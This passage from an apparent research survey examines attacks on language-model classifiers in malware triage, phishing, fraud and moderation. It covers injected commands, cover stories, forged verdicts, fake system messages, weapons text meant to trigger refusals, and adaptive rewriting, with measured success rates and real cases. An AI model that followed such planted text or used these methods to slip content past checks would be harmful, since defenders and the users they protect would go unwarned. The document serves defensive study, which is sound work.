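A real intruder, unlike the simulated one, seldom sees the verdict, so the results for repeated attempts probably overstate the danger in a SOC. They could also understate it, because the attacker was a small model and Canale's budget allowed it four attempts per case against Gemini 4. The figures are also for a model that decides alone. In Canale's complete pipeline, which limits what the model may close, the same kind of attacker hid none of the seven attacks it tried to hide.

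### Malware that claims to be a security product

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between instructions and stories when language models analysed malware. They added text to each malicious file without changing the malware's behaviour. The computer never runs this text, but the analysis software extracts it. The text described the program as a legitimate security product and its suspicious functions as normal for such a product.

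Without added text, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs. Injected instructions changed none of those 35 verdicts to benign, while the false story changed 30, using only one query per file. On Linux programs, the story changed 16 of 40 verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly still labelled the files malicious, but often with lower severity or confidence. A pipeline that sorts its queue by severity would show files with lowered severity to an analyst later.

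Although the attack used a single query, Choi and colleagues developed it through trial and error. They revised their approach after some models classified an earlier version as an attempt to excuse the malware, and settled on the final method before the main test.

They also tested a defence, a prompt telling the model to verify claims before accepting them, which cut the benign verdicts from 30 of 35 to 15. Such a prompt can make a model less likely to accept a claim, but it provides no evidence of who made the file. A valid digital signature from the named company would be much better evidence than a company name inside the file. Choi and colleagues recommend that analysis systems keep verified facts separate from claims an attacker could have written.

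### Why small edits can change a label

An attacker can also change an item's spelling, wording or order without changing its meaning. This can work because a classifier turns a continuous score into a discrete decision. That decision changes at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two answers tie or a probability reaches the operator's threshold.

With two possible answers, the probability of "benign" is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score for "benign" minus the score for "malicious". Suppose the operator closes alerts when this probability is above 0.97. An alert with d = 3.3 has a probability of 0.964 and stays open. If an edit raises d to 3.5, the probability becomes 0.971 and the alert closes, although the evidence is the same.

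Edits shift the score because the model doesn't compute it from meaning alone. A misspelling splits a word into different tokens, a synonym has different associations in the training data, and moving an answer to another place in the list can change its probability. Most of these shifts are small and as likely to hurt the attacker as to help. But an attacker who can test hundreds of edits can keep the one that moves the score furthest in the direction they want.

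*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often this succeeds against Jev. The study used 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including support triage and content moderation, and attacked only those Jev had answered correctly. For most methods, a language model proposed edits, and Jev's probabilities guided the next round. The twelve methods together flipped 46.3% of correct decisions. When the researchers repeated the unchanged request, Jev gave a wrong answer in only 0.17% of calls, so random variation explains almost none of the flips.

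The average conceals very large differences between methods. The table shows ten of the twelve.

| What the attacker changed or added | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | 2.4% |
| Sentence structure | 8.0% |
| Words, replaced by synonyms | 9.1% |
| Characters within words | 24.1% |
| Another person's opinion about the answer | 57.5% |
| Background that does not bear on the question | 67.4% |
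| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Command attached to a wrong answer option | 21.1% |
| False notice from an administrator | 86.1% |
| Command to give a particular answer | 92.0% |

Small edits worked poorly against Jev. Character changes worked best, but successful searches needed a median of 578 queries. Reordering the options had almost no effect, and an outsider usually can't do it because the operator writes the list. Changing the order of the evidence flipped 72% of decisions, but Hu and colleagues could test this on only 25 questions.

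Added text was far more effective, even without a command. When Hu and colleagues excluded the flawed arguments that contained typical command words, the rest still flipped 77.6% of decisions. In one customer support example, small edits left Jev's confidence in the correct answer at 1.00, while a flawed argument made it choose a wrong answer with at least 0.96 confidence.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *JevOut*, obtained similar results with ordinary background information that neither instructed the model nor made another answer correct. Within 64 tries, they redirected 61.4% of 508 correct decisions by Jev to a wrong answer chosen in advance. One added sentence was enough to redirect 41.5% of the decisions. A high initial probability gave only limited protection, since they still redirected 45.5% of the decisions in which Jev had given the correct answer a probability of at least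 0.9.

The tasks in this study were general knowledge, reasoning and tool selection, where the right answer often depends on interpretation. A security alert may contain harder evidence, such as a known malicious file, so background text may have less influence. Neither study measured lost cases in a SOC.

### When the edit changes the right answer

A changed label is sometimes correct. If an edit turns "login failed" into "login succeeded", the correct label may change too, and a good classifier should then change its output. Researchers who study small edits therefore have to check that the original label is still correct for the edited text.

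Hu and colleagues kept only 5,586 of their 7,802 altered questions after such a review, which was done by language models. The stricter of the two main checks agreed only moderately with another model's judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If every altered question that failed the review counts as an unsuccessful attack, the overall success rate falls from 46.3% to 32.3%.

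In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much this checking can matter. They created 10,093 altered texts by attacking Jev, then asked two outside models to answer each one without seeing the original label. An altered text passed only if both models gave the original answer. At least one edit changed Jev's decision on 69.7% of the items it normally got right, or 36.6% counting only edits that passed. For five other models given the same texts, the check lowered the rates from 39–52% to 12–23%.

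The check can also remove real successes, because an edit that fools Jev might fool the outside models too. Jev's true rate could therefore be somewhat above 36.6%, though many of the removed edits probably did damage the evidence.

The results for security incidents are less alarming than the overall figures, and give no clear evidence that small edits did more than ordinary inconsistency. Jev normally got 30 of these items right, and edits changed its decision on eight, but only three of the eight had an edit that passed the check. Jev also made errors on three of the 30 when Lan and colleagues repeated each unchanged request eight times. Spam messages were much more vulnerable. Edits that passed the check changed 54.6% of the decisions, compared with 2.1% for repeated requests. Lan and colleagues used their two most resource-intensive search methods on the spam but not on the incidents,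 which may account for part of the difference.

### Resisting edits and resisting injection

A model that handles rewording well can still follow injected instructions. Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on 141 edits and 374 injections that had often fooled an initial group of six models. The table shows accuracy for four models outside that group.

| Model | Before edits | After edits | Before injection | After injection |
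|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions | 91.4% | 77.9% | 85.3% | 57.2% |
| InnerJev-27B | 90.8% | 70.2% | 88.5% | 11.2% |
| Mica-4B | 79.4% | 51.1% | 71.9% | 54.0% |
| GLiNER2.5-340M | 49.6% | 46.8% | 45.5% | 16.6% |

InnerJev-27B lost less accuracy than Mica-4B when the wording changed, but far more when someone added an instruction. An operator who compared them only on wording changes would pick InnerJev-27B, which is much easier to hijack. The test items are deliberately difficult, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting failure rates in normal use.

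Edits succeeded against GLiNER2.5 only 11.4% of the time, the lowest rate of all 30 models, but injections redirected 55.3% of its correct decisions to the attacker's answer. The low rate for edits is limited evidence of resistance because the model got only about half of the unaltered items right, and success rates count only decisions that were correct before the attack. Reports should therefore always give ordinary accuracy beside success rates.

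### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test, each sent once. It measures resistance to those texts, while a real attacker can drop the ones that fail and try others. In Canale's tests, the adaptive attacker got flash-lite to close 15 more cases, although the results from the fixed instructions alone would have suggested that the model was almost immune to text written by an attacker.

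Hu and colleagues compared a single proposed edit with a full search on 465 combinations of a question and an attack method. The single edit flipped 13.1% of the decisions, and the full search flipped 43.2%. The gain comes from both the search's feedback and its additional attempts.

Xu and colleagues separated these effects more clearly. One background sentence, written without a particular wrong answer in mind, redirected 2.2% of Jev's decisions. A sentence aimed at a chosen wrong answer redirected 16.9%. Making up to 64 independently written attempts of this kind raised the figure to 48.0%, and refining the most promising ones raised it to 61.4%. Most of the increase therefore came from choosing a target and trying repeatedly, which needs no sophisticated method.

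A single-attempt success rate can't predict the result of many attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, at least one of n attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.169 and n = 64, success would be almost certain, but the measured rate was 48.0%. Some decisions must be easy to redirect and others very resistant. A tester has to attack each decision repeatedly to learn how resistant it is.

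Testing with even a slightly larger fixed set of attacks can reveal more. Lan and colleagues placed four standard kinds of injection in the material that Jev was judging. Each kind changed between 15.2% and 31.6% of its decisions, but at least one of the four worked in 46.3% of cases. The most effective kind also differed between models, so the strongest attack on one product may be a poor test of another.

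Fixed sets are still useful for comparing two versions of a classifier, because both receive the same items. To estimate resistance to attack, the tester should let the attacker adapt, and should report how many attempts the attacker had and what it could see. The number of attempts matters because a 50% success rate after one attempt indicates a much weaker classifier than the same rate after a thousand.

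### When the attacker has few tries or sees no verdict

Pandey and Bhujang describe an outside attacker who doesn't know the prompt's wording but knows that a language model reads the logs. This attacker has no access to the internal network, so they can't see whether a probability rises from one attempt to the next.

Attacks that make small edits depend most on feedback. The most effective character-level search that Lan and colleagues tested used an average of 5,756 queries per decision. An intruder who sent that many versions of an attack to a company's server would create thousands of log entries. Rewriting whole sentences took only 11 to 16 queries but changed far fewer decisions. In tests by Hu and colleagues, successful arguments and commands needed a median of 24 queries. Someone with a test account on a moderated website could send that many, but they would still be conspicuous in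 a company network.

Hiding the probabilities while showing the label helps only a little. An attacker can still tell from the label when to stop searching. On 140 of Jev's decisions, Xu and colleagues compared two searches, one that used probabilities to decide which texts to refine and one that used only the chosen label. Using probabilities raised the success rate by 7.1 percentage points.

Texts developed against one model often work on another. Hu and colleagues sent the texts they had developed against Jev to eight open models, without further search, and flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of correct decisions. Misspellings transfer less well than arguments. Among edits that had passed the label check, the most effective character-level method succeeded on 93.1% of items for Jev but on only 13% to 28% for the other five models. Cover stories can transfer too. When Canale replayed the adaptive attacker's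 texts against a smaller fine-tuned model, the share of prompts that closed a case rose from 28% to between 36% and 40%.

Attack texts prepared in advance also work less often when the question changes form. Lan and colleagues took texts with edits developed for multiple-choice questions and asked Jev yes-or-no questions about them instead. The attack's success rate fell from 28.7% to 20.3%, so writing one's own questions gives a little protection.

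When a filter uses public default settings, an attacker could prepare the whole attack without sending anything to the target. Hu and colleagues tested Agentgateway, an open-source program that can use Jev to screen requests before they reach a chatbot. Its official example rejects a request if Jev gives it a risk score of 2 or more. A request that asked the chatbot to abandon its rules scored 2.5. After the researchers added a flawed argument, the score fell to 1.8, and the request got through in all three trials. They had developed the argument for a different question and selected it using their own copy of the filter. The test was run on a local installation with a fixed reply in place of a real chatbot, so it shows that the filter failed but not how a chatbot would have responded.

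## What have real attackers tried?

Criminals and state-backed groups have been putting text aimed at language models into malware, software packages and web pages since at least January 2025. Security companies have described many of these attempts but have published much less about whether any of them fooled a security product in use.

### Asking for a harmless verdict

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products and shares them with security researchers. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained text telling any model that read it to drop its instructions, take on a different task and report that it had found no malware. It also searched the computer for private keys and set up an anonymous network connection, but it printed the stolen data on the screen instead of sending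 it anywhere. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) therefore describes it as a prototype or an isolated component.

Check Point Research gave Skynet's code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the injected text and continued their analysis. The text was a direct override, a type of injection that never changed a label in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) identifies the first attempt as FRUITSHELL, a short script that predates Skynet and lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Fetterman works for Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, and Talos's collection of such malware starts in January 2025. In a comment at the top of FRUITSHELL, its author told AI tools that they need not analyse the file and falsely described it as a harmless piece of arithmetic. Over the next 15 months,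 Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. This is weak evidence that the comment worked, because attackers who copy it usually can't see how a defender's model responds.

A malicious package on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular code checker, and sent passwords and access keys from developers' computers to the attacker. The security company Koi found unused text in version 1.2.1 describing the code as legitimate and instructing the reader to forget everything it knew. The package's survival could easily be mistaken for evidence that this text worked. Koi reported almost 17,000 downloads, and The Hacker News (2025) later reported 18,988.

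The text probably had little to do with those downloads. An open-source security project had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but npm left that version and the later ones available, and the vulnerability databases listed only 1.1.6. Koi doesn't know whether the text fooled any tool. Koi's own scanner looks for text of this kind and flagged the package because of it.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam web page designed to get past automated ad review. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, including claims that a compliance team had already checked the page. The scammers hid the text from human visitors by making it white on a white background, setting its size to zero or placing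 it outside the visible page. A script added some of the text only after the page had loaded.

In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but it words the claim more cautiously in the text and says it knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in use.

### Notices to AI reviewers on Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs small programs called Workers for its customers. In March 2026, its threat research team, Cloudforce One, noticed a surge in scripts that used Workers to relay other people's internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI code reviewers. The notices were in several languages and described the code as private, legitimate and safe.

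Cloudflare (2026) does not report how its own detection system classified that script, but the team did test the effect of such notices on other models. It took 100 scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them phishing pages and a third traffic relays, and scattered similar notices through the code. It then had seven unnamed models label each version. The table gives the share of scripts that each model labelled malicious. "Frontier" models are the developers' most capable ones, and the others are faster and cheaper.

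| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

Twenty notices made almost no difference on average, and 1,000 made five of the seven models more likely to flag the scripts. The thousands of lines of notices in the original script may well have made detection more likely. Two of the cheaper models detected fewer scripts with notices than without. One lost only four or five percentage points, but the other, which had the highest detection rate of the seven without notices, fell from 90% to 67% with 20 notices. An operator who had chosen that model for its 90% detection rate would have lost all of its advantage.

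Cloudflare also reports a "bypass zone" in which notices made up less than 1% of a file and the models detected only 53% of the scripts, compared with 67% when there were no notices. File size probably explains most of this drop. The same number of notices makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so files in this zone tend to be large, and the models missed most large files even without notices. They detected 18% of scripts above 3 megabytes without notices and 12% with 20 notices. Below 100 kilobytes, they detected 94% and 99%. Averaged over all the size groups, detection was 67% with or without the 20 notices.

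Large files are a bigger problem than the notices. A third of the scripts were above 3 megabytes, mostly because they included large, legitimate code libraries, and the models missed more than four fifths of them even when they contained no deceptive text. Some of these files were too long for a model to read in full. In others, the model read the malicious lines but overlooked them among thousands of harmless ones. Cloudflare compared different scripts rather than padding one script to different lengths, so the large files may also have been harder for other reasons. Even so, an attacker may evade a model more easily by including a large library than by adding a false statement.

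Cloudflare recommends that pipelines remove comments before the model reads the code, which is safe because comments don't affect what a program does. Removing comments would have removed the text from FRUITSHELL and the Workers script, but not from Skynet and the npm package, which stored it as ordinary data inside the program.

### From a false verdict to no verdict

Several attackers in 2026 tried to stop the model from finishing its analysis of a file, whereas earlier attackers had tried to make it classify the file as harmless.

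SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes one such program, which steals data from Mac computers and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures. They imitate the format an analysis program might use to report its status to a model. An AI agent that treated them as real could act as if its session had broken down and give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. Pandey and Bhujang's forged structure works similarly, but it supplies a verdict.

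SentinelLABS explains what the messages were for but reports no test of whether they work. None of VirusTotal's static engines, which examine a file without running it, detected the program when the report appeared on 23 June. The messages target language models rather than conventional scanners, so this result isn't evidence that they worked.

Later accounts can report attempted attacks as successful ones. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, describes the malware as causing triage agents to misread files or abort. A count of successful attacks based on such a database would include this one.

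Another group of attackers tried to make the model refuse. In June 2026, Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* described malicious packages on PyPI, Python's public package registry, that stole passwords and access keys from software developers. The main malicious file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material that AI companies train their models not to discuss. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) identifies the subject as nuclear and biological weapons. The computer skips the comment when it runs the file, but a model that reads the file from the top reaches the comment first.

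Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested a file of this kind on real AI products. The file came from the latest wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages and belongs to the same broader campaign. In Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, the results depended on the product and on how the tester reached it:

| Product | Result |
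|---|---|
| Claude, in every form tested | blocked |
| Gemini, through the programming interface | blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | found the malware and the injected text |

The refusals came from guardrails, separate safety layers that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and the models themselves had not been fooled. Cohen watched some answers form and saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before a guardrail deleted the text and substituted a refusal. A more capable model therefore does not help if its guardrail reacts to the same words. The two results for Gemini also show that operators have to test the exact service their pipeline calls, since a test in the chatbot would have falsely reassured them.

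Of the public cases, this test comes closest to showing a successful attack, because text from real attacks stopped commercial AI products from analysing malware. But the products were general assistants, not package scanners in daily use, and Cohen doesn't give the number of trials. The results also apply only to the products' settings in June 2026, which the vendors may have changed since.

The same technique soon appeared in an attack on a particular victim. On 31 August, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) described a malicious script with a comment containing a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET, the security company that found the comment, reports in *GuardBreaker* (2026) that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine to install a program that fetches further malware.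 ESET infers that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences, but doesn't report that the target had one or that the comment stopped any analysis.

Attackers have also combined these approaches or used large amounts of text instead. ESET cites a finding by the company StepSecurity, from the same broader campaign as the weapons text, of a prompt that told the model to report the package as clean. It also cites an npm package whose main file repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window. Cloudflare's results for large files suggest that this tactic could work, although nobody seems to have measured how well it worked for that package.

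### What the pipeline does next

A refusal helps the attacker only if the pipeline lets through packages that the model refuses to analyze, for example because it blocks a package only when the model's report contains the word "malicious". Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to conventional analysis, an isolated test computer or a person. The malicious package in that test had several features that can be detected without a language model. For example, it ran a program automatically on installation, even though it supposedly contained only type definitions.

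Malformed answers need the same treatment. In Cloudflare's tests, two of the frontier models sometimes responded to 1,000 notices with a refusal or text in the wrong format. Cloudflare left out malformed answers when it calculated that the models detected 99% of scripts made up mostly of notices. The detection rate would be lower in a pipeline that released every script without a readable verdict.

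A truncated file is harder to handle because truncation causes no visible error. If a program cuts a long file to fit the model's limit, the model can return a valid "harmless" label for the part it received, and a rule that fails closed on errors never applies. Decision models have this problem too, although they can't write a refusal. Jev, for example, accepts about 150,000 characters, roughly a twentieth of a 3-megabyte script. The pipeline has to record how much of each item the model received, and it should not release a whole file because the model labeled a twentieth of it "harmless".

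The injected text can itself be a useful warning, but defenders have to search the version of the item that the model will read. Some of the scam advertisement's text was encoded until the page ran in a browser, so a scanner that searched only the original page could miss words that the reviewing model later received. This limits Fetterman's argument that injected text must always be in plain text and is therefore always detectable.

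Text addressed to AI systems also doesn't prove bad intent. Unit 42 opens its article on these attacks by asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it. Cloudflare warns against misclassifying legitimate AI software because its documentation contains instructions or overstated claims of safety.

### Why successful attacks would be missing

By October 2026, Talos had identified 84 samples in four malware families that carried text aimed at AI analysts. In Talos's own tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This figure is an upper range for real attempts, not an average, and it doesn't measure how often a customer's scanner released one of the 84 samples.

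Researchers know about these samples because someone noticed the injected text. If an injection works, the scanner labels the file harmless and nobody has a reason to inspect it. The victim may discover the intrusion months later through a stolen password or a ransom demand, and by then the pipeline may no longer have the file or the model's answer. Even the attacker may not know whether the injection worked, because the file might have got through without it.

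Finding the text in a file that got through doesn't prove that the text caused the error, because models also miss malware for other reasons, as they did with most of Cloudflare's large scripts. To establish the cause, investigators would have to run the file several times with the text and several times without it, using the same model version, prompt and settings as in the attack. Usually only the operator or vendor can do this, and they have little commercial reason to publish the result. No such comparison seems to be public for a product that a real attacker had faced.

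Failed attempts go unreported too. A filter that blocks a malicious package may never record that the package contained an injection, and a security company is more likely to write about a new trick than another copy of an old one. The published cases therefore can't show how often these attacks succeed.

Searches for injected text also favour attacks that are easy to recognise. Google looked for suspicious text on the public web, had its Gemini model classify the candidates and had people check the results. Google acknowledges that this method can miss uncommon forms, and it describes what the attempts would do if successful, not what they achieved. An ordinary cover story is even harder to find. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, malware that described itself as a security product changed most of one model's verdicts without giving any command. A search for text addressed to AI systems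 would miss such a description, and an analyst who saw it might think it was meant only to deceive people.

The shortage of public cases from alert triage is only weak evidence that attackers haven't targeted it. All the cases above involve files, packages, scripts or web pages, which outsiders can download and examine. An instruction in a login attempt or a user-agent string stays in the victim's private logs, which only the victim and its suppliers can search.

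## How do the risks differ in content moderation, phishing and fraud detection?

Attackers get quicker and clearer feedback from a moderated website than from a security operations center (SOC). Systems that detect phishing (fake messages or web pages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and payment fraud fall somewhere in between. Moderation, phishing detection and fraud detection also differ in who suffers from a mistake and how soon anyone notices it.

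| | Content moderation | Phishing detection | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | any user, including people who break no rules | the attacker, who controls the whole email or page | the attacker, or a customer the attacker has deceived |
| What the attacker sees | whether the post stays up | what happens to a copy sent to the attacker's own mailbox | whether the payment clears or the insurer pays |
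| When the truth comes out | sometimes never, because people disagree about the rule | often within days, when a recipient reports the message | often weeks later, when a customer disputes the payment |
| Who suffers from a miss | readers and the post's targets | the recipient and the recipient's employer | the customer, the bank or the insurer |
| Who suffers from a false flag | the author, who may lose an account | people who miss a real email, or the owner of a blocked site | a customer who cannot pay or collect |

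A successful attack on fraud detection is hard to notice because fraudulent payments are disputed only after a delay. A bank that measures its classifier's accuracy this week has to count recent payments as honest if nobody has disputed them yet. Deceived customers cause a further problem because they may believe the scammer's cover story and write it in the payment note themselves, in words the scammer suggested.

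### Eight systems under the same attacks

The most direct comparison of these tasks is *Same Attack, Different Judge*, in which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent identical attack texts to eight systems under the same decision rules. They tested Jev, two general models from OpenAI, three open GLM models and two classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to recognise harmful content and Prompt Guard 2 to recognise injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).

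The four tasks were input moderation, injection detection, routing and phishing detection. Input moderation here means deciding whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, which is narrower than moderating a social network. Injection detection means finding instructions hidden in a tool's output, and routing means choosing an agent's next action. The main tests used 100 cases per condition, and every system that could do a task received the same cases. The table shows performance before any attack, with false alarms given as a share of harmless items.

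| System | Harmful requests found | False alarms | Injections found | False alarms | Phishing emails found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 97% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 97% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 98% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 98% | 0% | 77% | 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 98% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
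| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | 30% | 9% | 52% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | – | – | 64% | 5% | – | – |

Jev's 27% is worse than it would be in ordinary use, because the harmless requests came from a set designed to resemble the harmful ones. On routing, no system chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time. But the average probability Jev gave that action rose by 6.4 percentage points, more than four times the largest rise for any general model.

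Li and colleagues then added attacks to the items each system had flagged and measured how many got through. On input moderation, they tried eight forgeries of Jev's structured input, such as a field marking the content as approved by an earlier check, and none got a flagged item past Jev. Plain commands and excuses also had very little effect on any of the six systems in this test. The strongest attack added a sentence that asked only for a general explanation of why someone might want the harmful thing.

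Forgeries of the same kind began to work against Jev in phishing detection. A forged moderation verdict got 19% of the emails Jev had flagged through, a forged result from an earlier service got 24% through, and the two together got 29% through.

| System | Requests passed after the "why" sentence | Phishing passed after both forged verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 9% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 33% |
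| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 28% |
| The three GLM models | 15–28% | 8–11% |

The classifier may have been right to pass some of the requests after the "why" sentence was added. A chatbot that explains why people commit a crime does little harm if it leaves out the method, and Li and colleagues did not check how a chatbot would have answered.

The largest effect in the study was on Llama Guard 3, which flagged only 52 of the 100 phishing emails before the attack. Adding one sentence that described the email as a training example made it miss 62% of those, leaving about 20. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and it raised the share of injections that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. After the two forged verdicts, Jev still caught about 44 of the 100 phishing emails and the GLM models caught about 69 to 75.

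### Does a clear rule make a task easier to defend?

Li and colleagues suggest that Jev resists attacks when it has a clear rule to check, such as whether a request asks for something harmful. Phishing has no single sign, so the model must weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and a forged verdict can change its decision. The gap between zero and 29% fits this explanation, but other differences between the tasks could also cause it.

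One difference is the decision rule. In input moderation, a request passed only if Jev put the probability of each of four kinds of harm below 0.35. An email passed if the probability of phishing was below 0.5. An attacker therefore had to lower several probabilities by a large amount to get past moderation, but only one probability by a smaller amount to get past the phishing filter. The false alarm rate was 27% for moderation and 0% for phishing, which also suggests that the moderation test used a much stricter setting. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until both tasks had the same false alarm rate.

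Forged verdicts are also more believable in email because mail servers routinely add spam-check results to messages. This would explain why forged fields that gave a verdict on the content, such as a spam check marked clean, got 10% to 19% of flagged emails past Jev, while fields that claimed only an administrator's approval got 3% to 5% through. A mail system can remove such fields from incoming messages and add its own.

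The other models don't show the same pattern. The two OpenAI models passed more requests with the "why" sentence than emails with the forged verdicts, although some of those passes may have been correct. Jev's advantage on moderation nearly disappeared when the attacker could adapt. A search that added phrases one at a time succeeded on 5 of 50 requests and on 6 or 7 of 50 emails, depending on the version.

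The explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because only one of its tasks needs an overall judgment and the emails come from a single English collection. Another collection might give different results. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, found that rewriting the same messages by a different procedure significantly changed which ones detectors caught.

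### Moderation from a written policy

Content moderation rules differ between platforms and change often, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in phishing detection. A classifier trained on labelled posts has to infer the rules from those examples and needs retraining when the rules change. Other models instead take the written policy as input with each post.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind, which return a decision and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post takes too long on a large platform. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower internal version checks. In a pipeline like this, an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the model that reads the policy.

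In a hard test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labeled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. The additional training may have made it easier to manipulate. In a chat test where users tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the larger version resisted 73% of the time and its base model 78%. For the smaller version, the rates were 51% and 64%. OpenAI did not run this test on classification, so it is only weak evidence about moderation. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy. A moderator who copied that reasoning into a reply to an appeal might cite a rule that doesn't exist.

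In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the written policy of Bluesky, a social network, and compared them with the moderation system Bluesky uses. The researchers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts themselves and judged that 2.7% broke the policy. Bluesky's system caught 12% of these violations and flagged no posts wrongly. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67%, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were violations.

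The F1 score, which combines recall and precision in one number, was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky. It doesn't account for who is harmed by the errors. Gemini wrongly flagged an estimated 15 posts per 1,000, which would be 15,000 a day on a platform with a million daily posts. That may be acceptable if a flag adds a warning label, but not if it suspends the account. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only about 27 violations.

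A more detailed policy helped prevent false flags. The models flagged roughly half as many posts when they received enforcement rules and exceptions as well as category names. Llama Guard did not benefit. It scored 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model it is built on, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap.

### When people disagree about the label

Majumdar and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, and judged 16% of them acceptable. Their reviewers mostly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but they all worked on the same project, and a platform's users would probably disagree more.

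Google's Gemma 4 often labeled a post rude when Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labeled it acceptable. When the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it. An attacker can easily exploit this by wording an insult so that an exception seems to apply, and a reviewer may not agree that the model made a mistake by allowing it.

One response is to give the model a label for disputed cases. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, note that Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, has a "controversial" label for content that some policies allow and others forbid. A platform can send those posts to a human reviewer or apply its own rule.

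High scores on public tests are weak evidence that a moderation model can handle new attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten models that screen chatbot conversations. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data.

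### Users who rewrite until the post stays up

Moderation gives attackers the clearest feedback. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this feedback helps them. Its dataset contains 5,002 harmful posts from Chinese platforms, including gambling advertisements, spam and abuse. All had evaded the platforms' moderation until users reported them. Seven leading models missed 38.4% of these posts as written.

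The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 groups and had another language model develop a rewriting strategy for each group over 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as successful only if the moderating model let it through and the harmful meaning was still recognisable. The average success rate rose to 80.3%, with most of the gain in the early rounds. Success rates by category ranged from 62.5% for abuse to 91.7% for pornographic content.

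Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, but this did little to stop the attack. Its success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

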